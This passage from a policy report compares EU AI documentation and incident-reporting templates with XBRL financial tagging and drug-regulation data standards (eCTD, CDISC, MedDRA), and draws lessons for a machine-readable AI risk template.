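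The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* provides no schema for the Form and mentions no revision since July 2025. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of companies that have signed the Code. The taskforce's fourth meeting, in July 2026, focused on the safety and copyright chapters, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

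Completed forms are confidential unless a company chooses to publish them, so there is little evidence of how developers fill them in. The French developer Mistral AI has published technical documentation for its Mistral Large 3 model that uses one of the Form's headings, "Information on the data used for training, testing, and validation". Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes the full three-sentence description of the training data. The description mentions public, licensed, synthetic and user data but gives no quantities. Mistral may well have a fuller version ready for the AI Office.

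The Form has no field for the probability or severity of a harm. In the nearest items, the developer describes how it looked for unsuitable material and bias in its training data. The omission follows from the scope of the Form's chapter. Oliver and Bommasani explain that this chapter covers the documents every general-purpose developer must provide, and that the safety chapter covers the additional documents for models with systemic risk. Under the safety chapter, developers write the Model Report in free text. An official could therefore learn Birch's training energy to two significant figures but learn only that its biological risk is "moderate".

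### A compulsory form in public

Another EU form, the public summary of training content, provides much better evidence of what happens when AI developers fill in the same template. Its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others with legal rights find out what a model was trained on, so it doesn't cover risk either.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary using the Commission's template, including companies that release their models openly. The summary is due the day the model goes on the market, or by August 2027 for models on the market before 2 August 2025. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

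The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) has three sections, on the model, its data sources and how the company processed the data. It improves on the Form in one respect by including links to earlier versions in its version field. If a company trains a model on more data, it updates the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

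The size bands are much less useful. The three bands for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle band covers a ten-thousandfold difference, and many current models are in the top one. Mistral AI (2026) ticked more than 10 trillion tokens of text and between 1 million and 1 billion images in the summary for its Ministral 3 8B model, and ticked the same boxes for the smaller Ministral 3 3B.

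Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, describes trying to turn eleven models' summaries into a single dataset. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was in the top band for text, and so was SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. Every company ticked "publicly available datasets", so that box didn't distinguish them. The box for user data was more informative, because OpenAI and Meta ticked yes and several open developers ticked no. But a tick records only that a company used a source, so one licensed dataset counts the same as a thousand.

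There was no central register, so Maynard also had to collect the summaries from wherever companies had put them. The formats included PDFs, a plain-text file and an interactive web page whose answers Maynard extracted from the source code.

#### What the assessors found

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) developed a more systematic assessment in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The template is a six-page Word document without an identifier for each piece of information, so they created their own. For example, they split "provider name and contact" into two items because a company can supply one without the other. They ended up with 242 checks, weighted them by importance, and combined them into scores for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act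 on it).

Researchers found only five summaries in January 2026. Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored 92.9% for transparency. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33.3%, though Microsoft may not have meant its document to be an official summary. Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Hugging Face did much better with SmolLM3 but left out one of the fields on synthetic data and put the answer in the next field, which was for a different category of model. A program reading the fields in order would record something false, though a person could work out what happened.

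The scores depend on judgement. One person scored each summary, another checked the result, and the researchers chose the weights themselves. They counted optional items as compulsory, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke the law. A high score may also mean that a model had little to disclose. Bria AI, for example, trained only on licensed data, so few questions applied to it.

Blankvoort and colleagues found the prose answers hard to assess consistently because they varied so much in form, even though every company had started from the same template. They recommend more structured questions, particularly about versions and dates, and a guide to the expected answers. They also want the AI Office to host all the summaries on one website, with an online form for filling them in.

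Many more companies had published by the time enforcement began, but the quality was lower. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports average grades of about C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. (Blankvoort and Pandit work at the lab, which is at Trinity College Dublin.) The template requires companies to list the 10% of web domains they scraped most heavily, with a shorter list for small firms. The lab found no company that named the websites it crawled. Most companies named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without specifying which dated versions they used. Google covered whole families of models in one document, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries that often revealed important differences within a family.

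The latest list on the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* site has 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models that the lab believes should have a summary but don't. One summary from Pleias, a small French developer, earned A+ for both transparency and usefulness. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has earned more than C+ for either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, has C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

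A legal duty and the threat of a large fine have produced documents with roughly the same layout, but the largest developers still answer specific questions vaguely or not at all. Enforcement began only a few months ago, so the companies may improve now that they can be fined. The template has not changed so far. The Commission kept the option of reviewing it before August 2026, but its FAQ mentions no new version.

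### The form for when something has gone wrong

Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents, and the Commission published a template for this on 4 November 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) records. It comes in PDF and Word formats, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). (A separate draft template, for high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring, falls under another article of the AI Act.)

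The fields follow Measure 9.2 of the Code. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law-firm group's guide, lists them:

- start and end dates, or the best approximation
- the harm, and the victim or group affected
- the chain of events that led to it
- the model involved
- the evidence of the model's involvement
- the company's response
- what the company recommends that authorities do
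- a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed
- related patterns from monitoring the model in use, such as data on near misses

The first report covers everything down to the recommendations. Updates follow every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a complete final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. If the company lacks some information at first, it must record that fact, which is more informative than "N/A". The form has no field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, though act legal remarks that one would expect it. Without this field, a program counting reports could mistake three filings about one incident for three incidents.

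This is the only one of the three forms with a field for harm, and it applies only after the harm has occurred. The deadlines for the first report do at least sort harms into rough classes:

| Type of incident | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | 5 days |
| death of a person | 10 days |
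| serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A risk template could borrow some of these classes for its list of harms, but it would need to add a measure of each harm's size. An incident that kills one person has the same reporting deadline as one that kills a thousand, and the number of victims appears only if the company includes it in its description of the harm.

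## How XBRL makes financial figures comparable, and where it fails

The EU forms mostly store their answers in Word files and PDFs. In 2009, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, began requiring companies to file their accounts in XBRL, the Extensible Business Reporting Language. XBRL is a free standard for attaching a machine-readable label, or tag, to each figure in a report. The SEC phased in the requirement over three years, from the largest companies to the smallest. Researchers have since used filings from thousands of companies to test whether tags make figures comparable, with mixed results.

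### One revenue figure, written out

Harbour Tools, an invented manufacturer, reports European revenue of $412 million for 2025. XBRL records that number as a "fact", which is a value plus the details a program needs to interpret it.

| Part | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 412000000 | the amount |
| Concept | us-gaap:Revenues | the entry for revenue in the US accounting taxonomy |
| Entity | 0009999999 | the company's registration number with the SEC |
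| Period | 2025-01-01 to 2025-12-31 | the dates the amount covers |
| Unit | USD | US dollars |
| Precision | -6 | correct to the nearest million |
| Dimension | region: Europe | the part of the business the amount covers |

In the file, the fact takes up one line:

```
<us-gaap:Revenues contextRef="Y2025-Europe" unitRef="USD" decimals="-6">412000000</us-gaap:Revenues>
```

"Y2025-Europe" points to a separate block, called a context, that holds the registration number, the dates and the region. Every other fact about Europe in 2025 points to the same block, so the company enters those details once. A context can also mark an amount as actual, projected or budgeted.

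Each part prevents a misreading. Without the precision, 412000000 looks exact to the dollar, when the true figure could be anywhere from $411.5 million to $412.5 million. Without the region, a program would mistake European sales for the whole company's. Harbour can file the same concept again with no region to give its total, or with a product line instead.

At first, companies filed the tagged data as an attachment to the readable report, so the two could disagree. Inline XBRL puts the tags inside the web page that people read. An investor sees "412" in a table whose figures are in millions, and software extracts the full fact from the same place. By the 2020 fiscal year, 3,479 of 5,658 companies were filing their annual reports this way, according to the SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024), a running series of staff analyses.

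### The dictionary behind the tags

The tag "us-gaap:Revenues" is useful only because every company can look up what it means. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, also maintains the taxonomy for them. The taxonomy had more than 9,000 tags by 2014, according to Fortune's *One step backward for corporate accountability* (2014).

A taxonomy entry gives a concept a readable label, in several languages if necessary, and specifies the type of value it takes. It also records whether the amount covers a period, like revenue, or a single date, like cash in the bank. Most usefully for comparison, an entry can cite the accounting rules behind the concept. In the taxonomy for international accounting standards, for example, the entry for operating cash flow can cite one paragraph that defines the concept and another that explains how to calculate it.

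FASB revises the taxonomy every year as the accounting rules change. It released the 2026 edition in December 2025, according to XBRL US, an association that promotes the standard. Even the tags for revenue from contracts may change again, since XBRL US reports that FASB asked for comments on new changes to them in autumn 2026. Each edition's technical name includes its year, as XBRL US's *2025 US GAAP* shows, so a program can tell which edition's definition a company used.

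### Sums, signs and errors

The taxonomy also describes how concepts add up. Gross profit, for instance, is revenue minus the cost of sales. The taxonomy expresses this by giving revenue a weight of +1 and cost of sales a weight of −1:

gross profit = (+1 × revenue) + (−1 × cost of sales)

If Harbour's total revenue is $900 million and its cost of sales is $600 million, its gross profit is $300 million. Printed accounts often show costs in brackets, which accountants read as a minus sign. If a clerk copies "(600)" into the XBRL file as −600, the software calculates 900 − (−600), gets $1.5 billion, and reports that this doesn't match the $300 million in the filing.

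This kind of mistake was common at first. In *Does it add up?*, Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues (2010) examined the first round of filings, from about 400 large corporations. In a quarter of the filings, at least one reported total differed from the sum of its parts. The main cause was that companies mishandled the taxonomy's assumptions about debits and credits, which determine whether an amount should be positive or negative. They made these errors even though they were among the richest companies in the country and were tagging figures they had already worked out for their ordinary accounts.

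Errors were still common a decade later. XBRL International's *Why Tagging Errors mean Trouble*, from about 2020, reports that the Data Quality Committee at XBRL US found at least one error in 34% of recent filings. The Committee looks for many kinds of mistake, while Debreceny and colleagues tested only the sums, so this figure does not mean that quality had fallen.

The Committee publishes its validation rules for free, so companies can run them before filing. XBRL US's *Check your work* claims clear evidence that using the rules makes filings more accurate, although XBRL US is judging its own product. XBRL US blames the errors largely on unclear guidance about how to use the taxonomy and on companies not knowing that their filings contain mistakes. Public rules address the second problem directly, so the claim is plausible.

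### When a company makes its own tag

No taxonomy covers every item in every company's accounts, so XBRL lets companies create their own tags, called extensions or custom tags. Under the SEC's rules, a company may do so "if and only if an appropriate tag does not exist" in the standard list. It may not create a tag just because it dislikes the wording of the standard label.

A bad extension can leave a company out of a comparison. Fortune gives the example of an investor who searches for the revenue tag to compare revenue growth across an industry. If one company has made its own tag for revenue, the search misses that company, and the investor may never notice. Fortune also warned that managers could use extensions to hide poor results.

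In *Flex or Break?*, Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues (2011) examined how companies used this freedom in a subset of filings from April 2009 to June 2010. They found that 40% of the extensions were unnecessary because the taxonomy already had a tag with the same meaning. Another 21% split a standard item into parts or merged several into one. Companies presented 30% as new concepts, but many of these were variants of existing ones, so few of the extensions described something the taxonomy lacked.

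The sample comes from the first year of filing, when companies were still learning. But the average share of custom tags has hardly changed in recent years. SEC staff put it at 18% in annual reports for 2017 and 17% for 2019. It rose to around 20% in 2020, and XBRL US (2025) summarises the latest SEC figures as 18% for 2023 and 17% for 2024. These figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the staff left out text tags in the earlier years and apparently included them later.

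Other published figures differ much more. XBRL US (2018) gives a rate of 9% for American companies in 2017, half the SEC's figure for the same year. It doesn't explain the gap, but one possible cause is the treatment of footnotes. Among companies that file with the SEC under international accounting standards, the 2019 rate was 19% for the main financial statements alone and 42% with footnotes, according to XBRL US (2020). Anyone quoting a "custom tag rate" therefore has to specify what it counts.

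A high number of extensions can also be harmless. *Visual Comparison of Extensions at Report Element Category Level* reports that Realty Income, a property company, had the most at the time, with 4,399. Of these, 4,123 were "members", the individual entries along a dimension, like "Europe" in Harbour's revenue figure. A property company may well need thousands of its own names for the things it owns, and these names do not stop anyone from finding its revenue. The SEC's analyses leave members out for this reason or a similar one.

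Some extensions may help. *The Impact of Extensions in XBRL Disclosure on Financial Information Environment* finds that they made companies' financial information worse for investors in the early stage of XBRL and better in the late stage, which it interprets as a learning curve. Overusing extensions still seems to be a bad sign. *Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* (2025) concludes that overuse reflects weaknesses in a company's disclosure, and that these weaknesses diminish when SEC staff review the filing. A rule against unnecessary extensions therefore works better when someone reviews the filings.

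### Did tagging make accounts more comparable?

Dhole, Lobo and colleagues (2015) found in *Effects of the SEC's XBRL mandate on financial reporting comparability* that companies' financial statements became less comparable in the first years after the SEC required XBRL. They also found that companies with more extensions had less comparable statements. This does not prove that extensions reduced comparability, because a company with an unusual business would probably need more of them and be harder to compare anyway.

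Dhole and colleagues also looked at individual items. Depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life, was as comparable after the mandate as before. Selling, general and administrative expenses became less comparable. Companies have more discretion over what to put in this broad category. The researchers concluded that the mandate's effect depended on how much discretion an item allows.

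*Impact of XBRL on Financial Statement Structural Comparability* reports the opposite overall result, a significant and consistent improvement after the mandate, but it measures whether companies structure their statements in similar ways. Both findings could be true, since companies might arrange their accounts more alike while the amounts inside them became harder to compare. This is the same distinction drawn earlier for AI templates, between consistent format and comparable content.

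Research on other effects is just as divided. *Does XBRL help improve data processing efficiency?* found no significant effect on efficiency and suggested that regulators might need to reconsider the requirement. *Impact of XBRL adoption on financial reporting quality* compared countries and linked XBRL to better reporting, and the link was stronger in developing countries. *Reimagining Financial Reporting*, a review of 155 articles published between 2002 and 2025, found benefits such as shorter audit delays, but also more complex reports and uneven effects on analysts' forecasts. Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different outcomes in different countries. Timing probably matters too, because a study of the first two years mostly captures beginners' mistakes by companies and software vendors.

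The SEC hoped that tagged data would help small investors catch up with large ones. In the year after the mandate, the gap between buying and selling prices widened around the annual reports of companies that had adopted XBRL. A wider gap usually means traders are worried about dealing with somebody better informed, so large investors with their own software may have benefited first. However, small investment institutions improved their stock picking around annual reports more than large ones did after the mandate, which supports the SEC's hope. The two results rest on different measures, and small institutions may have needed longer to acquire the tools.

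Comparability seems useful to regulators, because an official who can compare similar accounts can see which one is odd. Nam and Thompson (2021), in *Does Financial Statement Comparability Facilitate SEC Oversight?*, found evidence that the SEC is better at identifying filings with poor accounting when companies' statements are comparable.

The written parts of annual reports also became harder to read among the first companies to adopt XBRL, according to *Reporting Technologies and Textual Readability*. The effect was concentrated in smaller companies and those that disclosed more numbers. If AI developers reacted in the same way, a regulator would get tidier risk figures but less readable explanations of them, which could leave it worse off while the figures are still so hard to interpret.

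Companies spend about 53 hours on each XBRL submission, and more than 8,000 of them file, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Eyes Extension for Interactive Financial Data Filings from 8,000 Firms* (2025), a summary of an SEC notice. One annual and three quarterly reports therefore take about 212 hours a year. That burdens a company with two accountants far more than a multinational, and *Reimagining Financial Reporting* lists higher costs for smaller firms among the drawbacks researchers have found. Cost is a weaker objection to an AI risk template, because the American duties to report on catastrophic risk apply only to large developers.

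### Revenue had a definition before it had a tag

By 2009, accountants had been arguing for decades about when a sale counts as revenue, and the accounting rules contained their answers. At Harbour Tools, those rules determine whether a deposit on an undelivered order is revenue. Harbour's accountants apply the rules and auditors check the result, so the clerk only has to find the right tag for a number that already exists.

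AI risk has no equivalent of accounting standards for a taxonomy to cite. Tagging would not have made the estimate from Alder, the invented company, comparable with its rival's, because nobody had decided which attacks to count. A probability of catastrophe also depends on more judgement than almost anything in a company's accounts, so it is more like administrative expenses than depreciation. If the pattern Dhole and colleagues found carries over to AI risk, tagging estimates without first defining them would do little to make them comparable.

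Shared definitions are not enough either. Many countries have required listed companies to adopt the same international accounting standards. Researchers writing on a London School of Economics blog found that this improved comparability only marginally overall. Comparability improved substantially only among companies that complied closely, and the effect was larger in countries with stricter enforcement. Companies that switched also became less comparable with domestic private companies that kept the old national rules.

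Sustainability reporting is a closer parallel to AI, because the tags arrived soon after the definitions. The International Sustainability Standards Board issued its first two standards in June 2023 and a taxonomy for them in April 2024. The EU adopted its own sustainability standards in July 2023, and its advisers published a taxonomy in August 2024. Six months later, before most companies had used the standards, the European Commission proposed to simplify them. Each changed definition requires a revised tag, and figures from before and after the change may not be comparable. A regulator that tags AI risk estimates early will probably have to revise its tags several times.

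### The Financial Data Transparency Act

Congress has tried to extend standardised data to the rest of American financial regulation. The Financial Data Transparency Act, which became law in December 2022, requires nine agencies, including the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, to agree on joint data standards. These agencies run more than 500 separate collections of information, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Regulatory Reporting Reform* (2026). They receive some of this information in XBRL and some through web forms or as PDFs.

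GAO points to two countries that went further by giving the whole government one dictionary of data fields. According to a white paper it cites by the Data Foundation and the accounting firm PwC, the Netherlands cut the number of different data elements that companies report from about 200,000 to 4,500 in roughly a decade. Australia cut its reporting terms from 35,000 to 7,000 between 2008 and 2014. Presumably, many of the old terms were different names for the same item.

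The American agencies were supposed to finish their joint rule by December 2024. They published it in June 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. The FDIC's *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards* (2026), which gives the text of the rule, sets common codes for companies, dates, currencies, countries and some financial products. It does not change what any company has to file. Most of the agencies must now write their own rules, to take effect within two years of the joint rule. They may depart from the joint standards where they consider them unsuitable.

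The rule lists properties that a format should have as far as practicable, such as being searchable and free to use, and having a schema with clear definitions where appropriate, but it does not choose a file format or a taxonomy. The agencies considered adopting specific taxonomies, including the one for American accounting rules, but decided against it, arguing that a list of properties leaves room for new technology and that formats with these properties will probably work together. XBRL US (2025) had criticised the proposed version for not specifying a single standard for what the data mean, and this criticism seems fair. Common codes for companies and dates let an official match records from two agencies, but the official still can't tell whether both agencies mean the same thing by "loan loss". An AI template that standardised only model names and dates would have the same weakness.

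The rule is more helpful on "machine-readable", a term Illinois uses for AI risk summaries without defining it. Federal law defines machine-readable data as data that a computer can easily process without human help or any loss of meaning. In the agencies' view, a PDF or web page qualifies only if its data follow a schema and taxonomy. An ordinary system card in PDF would fail that test. The federal definition doesn't bind Illinois, but a state official drafting guidance could borrow it.

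Some of the affected organisations are resisting, including cities, school districts and other public bodies that issue bonds. XBRL US (2025) counted 127 comments that raised concerns about cost, feasibility or usefulness, and replied that some reporting tools are free. In *SEC's Sanchez signals flexibility, phase-in options for FDTA rules*, Devitt (2026) reports that final standards for the municipal bond market are still years away and that the SEC will probably tailor them to that market.

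### What an AI risk template could borrow

XBRL's history supports a fairly strict approach to extensions. XBRL International's *Still too many Extensions?* (2017) accepts that regulators need to allow extensions to get complete financial statements, but says regulators should constrain their use. The harm depends on which part of the record a company customises. Realty Income's thousands of extra members left its main figures easy to find, while a single custom tag for revenue can remove a company from a comparison. A risk template could therefore let developers add scenarios or types of harm, but not their own versions of the probability, the horizon or the outcome threshold.

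Each extension should also have an anchor, which is a link to the nearest standard concept. EU rules require this for most extensions in the main financial statements of listed companies. If Harbour Tools starts renting out equipment and creates a tag for rental revenue, it links the tag to the standard one for revenue and marks it as narrower. A program that searches for revenue can then find the rental figure and identify it as only part of the total. An item that merges several standard concepts needs a link to each. In an AI template, a developer that adds "attack on crops with a plant disease" would anchor it to "biological attack". An official searching for biological risk would find the estimate and see that it covers less than the standard category.

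Anchors would have been useful for many of the extensions in *Flex or Break?*, since most of them repeated, split, merged or varied something already in the taxonomy. But anchors depend on companies choosing the right link, and a company that wanted to avoid comparison could choose a misleading one.

The validation rules should be public and free, so that every developer can run the regulator's tests before filing. They should also be updated together with the taxonomy. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which collects accounts from American energy companies, releases its taxonomies and validation rules as a single numbered version. Public rules would probably catch fewer mistakes in risk estimates than in accounts, because most risk estimates have no totals to check against. A balance sheet has many totals that must match, and Debreceny and colleagues could detect the error they found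 in a quarter of early filings only because the sums were wrong.

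## How drug regulators standardise submissions, data and safety updates

An application to sell a new drug resembles an AI developer's safety report more closely than company accounts do. Accounts are mostly figures, while a drug application also contains laboratory reports, manufacturing records, trial results and long written arguments. Drug regulators have standardised the index to these documents, the data behind the trial results, and the reports of harm made once patients are taking the drug.

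### An index that keeps its history

Regulators and drug companies write shared rules through ICH, the International Council for Harmonisation. They agreed on the contents of an application before they designed an electronic format for it. ICH's *Electronic Common Technical Document Specification* (2008) took the existing list of documents and added a folder structure and an index that software can read. The electronic version, or eCTD, has five modules:

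- Module 1: forms and prescribing information, which differ by region
- Module 2: summaries
- Module 3: what the drug contains, and how the company makes and tests it
- Module 4: studies in animals and laboratories
- Module 5: studies in people

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received 429,879 submissions at its main drug centre in the year to September 2025, according to its *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program 2025 Annual Assessment* (2026). Of these submissions, 84% were in eCTD format and 0.5% were on paper.

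The index has an entry for each document, with its title, location and checksum. A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, so the regulator can detect a damaged or altered copy. Each entry also has an "operation", which shows how the document relates to earlier ones. Suppose an invented company, Linden, applies to sell a blood-pressure drug called L-40 and later sends three updates.

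| Submission | What Linden sends | Operation | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | shelf-life report A and impurity report B | new | A and B current |
| 0001 | shelf-life report C, with longer-term data | replace A | A replaced, C current |
| 0002 | report D, with results for hot climates | append to C | C and D both current, D attached to C |
| 0003 | no file | delete B | B no longer relevant |

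The regulator's archive keeps every document. After the "delete", report B is still there, with a note that reviewers should disregard it, perhaps because Linden sent it by mistake. A company can't replace the same document twice, so Linden's next shelf-life report has to replace C, not A. Reviewers can therefore always find the current document and trace its earlier versions. An AI regulator would want to be able to do the same with risk estimates.

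The index is machine-readable, but most of the documents are PDFs. Software can tell that report C replaced report A, but a person has to read both to find that the shelf life fell from 24 months to 18. The replacement operation doesn't record a reason for the change either. The FDA has been developing structured data for manufacturing information, and expects that work to continue under a forthcoming ICH guideline.

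ICH limits extensions about as strictly as XBRL's history suggests a regulator should. Companies can add their own headings only below the lowest standard ones, and ICH discourages them from adding any. It was less careful with the names of substances, manufacturers and ingredients. Companies type these in as free text, and the 2008 specification has no standard list of terms. If Linden enters "silicon dioxide" in one submission and "silica" in the next, software may treat them as two ingredients.

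### Version 4.0, after sixteen years

The next version of the eCTD, version 4.0, deals with this problem while keeping the same five modules. Companies attach keywords to each document, and regulators maintain controlled vocabularies that they can update without changing the software, according to the consultancy IQVIA. One document can also replace several, or several can replace one, according to *Electronic Common Technical Document (eCTD)*, a guide by the software vendor SimplerQMS. In the older version, each entry could replace only one earlier entry, so a company that merged three reports into one had to work around the format.

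ICH's *eCTD Next Major Release Business Requirements Collation* (2010) listed what the next version of the eCTD should do, and ICH approved that version, 4.0, in December 2015. *FDA, EMA officials encourage companies to pilot eCTD 4.0* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA started accepting new applications in version 4.0 in September 2024 and will require it by 2029. If the FDA keeps to that date, version 4.0 will have taken nearly two decades to go from a list of requirements to compulsory use.

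| Region | Voluntary use of version 4.0 | Compulsory use |
|---|---|---|
| United States | since September 2024 | by 2029 |
| European Union, central approval route | since December 2025 | early 2028 |
| Japan | before April 2026 | since April 2026, for new electronic applications |
| Brazil and Australia | expected in 2027 | no date |

The European and Japanese dates come from IntuitionLabs, a software company, and those for Brazil and Australia from EXTEDO, another vendor. The European date has moved twice. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) first planned compulsory use for 2026, according to its *eCTD v4.0 Timeline*. By 2025 the plan was 2027, according to DIA Global Forum's *eCTD v4.0*. An EMA official told Eglovitch's conference that a single system is difficult because member states have different legal requirements and review software.

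EXTEDO's *US FDA CDER Publishes Top Reasons for eCTD v4 Rejection* reports FDA figures showing that 74% of eCTD version 4.0 submissions in 2025 contained errors, compared with 1.7% in the older version. Only 39 submissions used the new version and 361,629 used the old one, so the first figure mostly describes beginners. The FDA is still working on the software to convert existing applications.

Companies object most to redoing old files. ICH has a separate plan to restructure the manufacturing section, and an industry commenter quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, warned that this would take great effort for drugs already on sale "without benefit regarding quality, safety and efficacy". The objection seems fair where nobody plans to compare old files with new ones. An AI regulator would have fewer old filings to convert, but it couldn't wait nineteen years for a format,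 because developers replace their models within months.

### Following one figure back to a patient

The FDA also requires the data behind a company's study reports, in formats from CDISC, the Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium. Companies use three of its standards together:

- SDTM (Study Data Tabulation Model) holds the data as investigators collected them, with one table for blood pressure and other vital signs, another for side effects, and so on.
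- ADaM (Analysis Data Model) holds the data that statisticians use to calculate the results.
- Define-XML is a dictionary that the company sends with the datasets. It gives the meaning of each column, the type of value it takes and, for a calculated column, the rule behind the calculation.

Suppose Linden reports that L-40 lowered systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, by an average of 9 points over 12 weeks. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that only four patients took the drug. A reviewer who wants to check the 9 starts with the ADaM data:

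| Patient | Before treatment | Week 12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 150 | 138 | −12 |
| 102 | 146 | 142 | −4 |
| 103 | 158 | 144 | −14 |
| 104 | 149 | 143 | −6 |

The four changes add up to −36, an average of −9. To find where patient 101's starting value of 150 came from, the reviewer checks the Define-XML file, which defines it as the average of the last two readings before the first dose. The SDTM data include those readings, 152 and 148, with their dates. Linden also supplies a blank trial form marked to show which box each SDTM column came from. An inspector can use the patient's number and the date to compare the readings with the patient's notes at the hospital.

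If Linden had used only the last reading, 148, the recorded fall in patient 101's blood pressure would have been 10 points instead of 12. Both methods are defensible, and a reviewer with the data can recalculate the result either way. The "measurement methodology" fields in the EU's Model Documentation Form don't collect the data that an official would need to try another method.

The weakest point in the process is the hospital, where staff often retype information from a patient's electronic record into a separate system for the trial. The FDA acknowledges that this slows staff down and introduces errors, and it is testing a direct transfer with the University of California San Francisco. The standards also leave room for judgement, and the FDA sees "wide variation" in how companies interpret them, according to the trade publication Citeline's *Data Standards*.

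### Filings that the FDA won't open

The FDA told companies in December 2014 that they would have to use its data standards. For marketing applications, the requirement covered studies that started after 17 December 2016. The agency monitored submissions for almost five years before rejecting any. Since 15 September 2021, its software has automatically rejected submissions that break certain rules, so reviewers never see them.

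| Rule | The submission must have | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1734 | a trial summary file with the study's start date | the FDA can't determine which standards apply |
| 1735 | correct tags on the datasets and their dictionary | reviewers can't filter the files by type |
| 1736 | the basic data on each participant or animal, and the dictionary | reviewers lack essential files |
| 1789 | a file that links every document to its study | reviewers may not find the document |

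The start date is included because it determines which version of each FDA standard a study has to follow, as Premier Research, a contract research firm, explains. A company that doesn't know the date must leave it blank and enter a code for the reason in the next column. This is better than the EU form's ambiguous "N/A".

Chen (2019), in *Update on Technical Rejection Criteria for Study Data*, reports how often submissions broke the FDA's published rules before the agency enforced them. From December 2016 to March 2018, 1,032 of 3,221 submissions with study data (32.0%) would have failed. Under slightly revised rules, the figure for 2018 was 21.6%.

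The FDA (2022) then tracked the start of enforcement in half-month periods. In the last two weeks of warnings, 43.1% of submissions with relevant study data broke a rule, compared with 11.4% in the first half of March 2022. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the rate fluctuated and was still 36.7% in early November. But rejection probably did make companies more careful, because from mid-November the rate stayed between 9.0% and 16.3%, below the 2018 average, even though the FDA was by then checking more rules.

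Most of the errors were trivial. Violations of Rule 1734 accounted for 58% of the errors in the first six months, and in about two-thirds of those cases the company had left out the trial summary file. According to the FDA's *Study Data Technical Rejection Criteria* (2022), a four-column version of the file would have been enough for many older animal studies. To help companies comply, the FDA published a worksheet for checking submissions and offered to test sample submissions in advance.

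By 2023, the FDA was rejecting only about 1% of eCTD submissions, according to *Study Data Rejections in eCTD Submissions* (Crandall, 2024). That figure can't be compared with the 11.4% because it covers all 331,647 submissions, including many with no study data. A fairer comparison is between the FDA's counts of submission errors under Rule 1789, which were 104 in the first six months of enforcement and 65 in all of 2023.

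These rules test only whether the files are present and correctly labelled, so Linden could enter every blood pressure wrongly and still pass. A contributor to the industry forum thread *Technical rejection* explains that the FDA assesses data quality separately and tells its reviewers about any problems so they can decide how much each one matters. Separating the two checks is sensible because a program can reliably detect a missing file but often can't tell whether a strange value is an error.

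The evidence that standard data help reviewers is weaker. The FDA lists plausible benefits: reviewers can search by type of file, connect a study to its entry in a public registry, and load datasets straight into analysis software. But the section on the "impact of requiring standards" in its 2025 assessment does not measure the time saved or any effect on decisions. An FDA presentation also quotes ICH as saying that the common format has "eliminated the need to reformat" information for different regulators. But under ICH's own specification, companies are not expected to build one submission that every region could accept.

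The FDA tests new formats before it adopts them. Companies still send study data in a file format from the 1980s. In 2025, volunteers sent the FDA data from eight studies in both that format and a modern alternative. The FDA concluded that the new format was no better than its existing process, and that adopting it too early could make reviewers less productive.

### Counting harm after approval

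A trial with a few thousand patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 50,000. Regulators therefore collect reports on individual patients after a drug goes on sale. ICH's format for these is E2B(R3), and a report in this format includes:

- an identification number that stays with the case worldwide, so that later reports update it
- the patient's age, sex and medical history
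- each drug the patient took, and whether the reporter suspects it
- each reaction, with its dates, its outcome and the reason it counts as serious
- a written account of what happened

Since April 2026, the FDA has also required this format for individual reports from commercial trials of drugs it hasn't yet approved. It received more than 50,000 of them in 2025, when the format was optional.

Reporters code each reaction in MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. If a doctor writes "heart attack", the coder selects that term, and MedDRA links it to the preferred term "myocardial infarction", which belongs under "cardiac disorders". If another doctor writes "myocardial infarction", software counts the two cases together. Drug regulators have therefore largely solved the problem of inconsistent terms, which AI filings would face if some used "bioterrorism" and others used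 "CBRN misuse".

The maintainers of MedDRA release two new versions a year, and each E2B report includes the version the coder used. If the maintainers move a term from one group to another, the counts for both groups change even though the reported cases are the same. Obsolete terms stay in the dictionary with a flag, so old reports remain readable.

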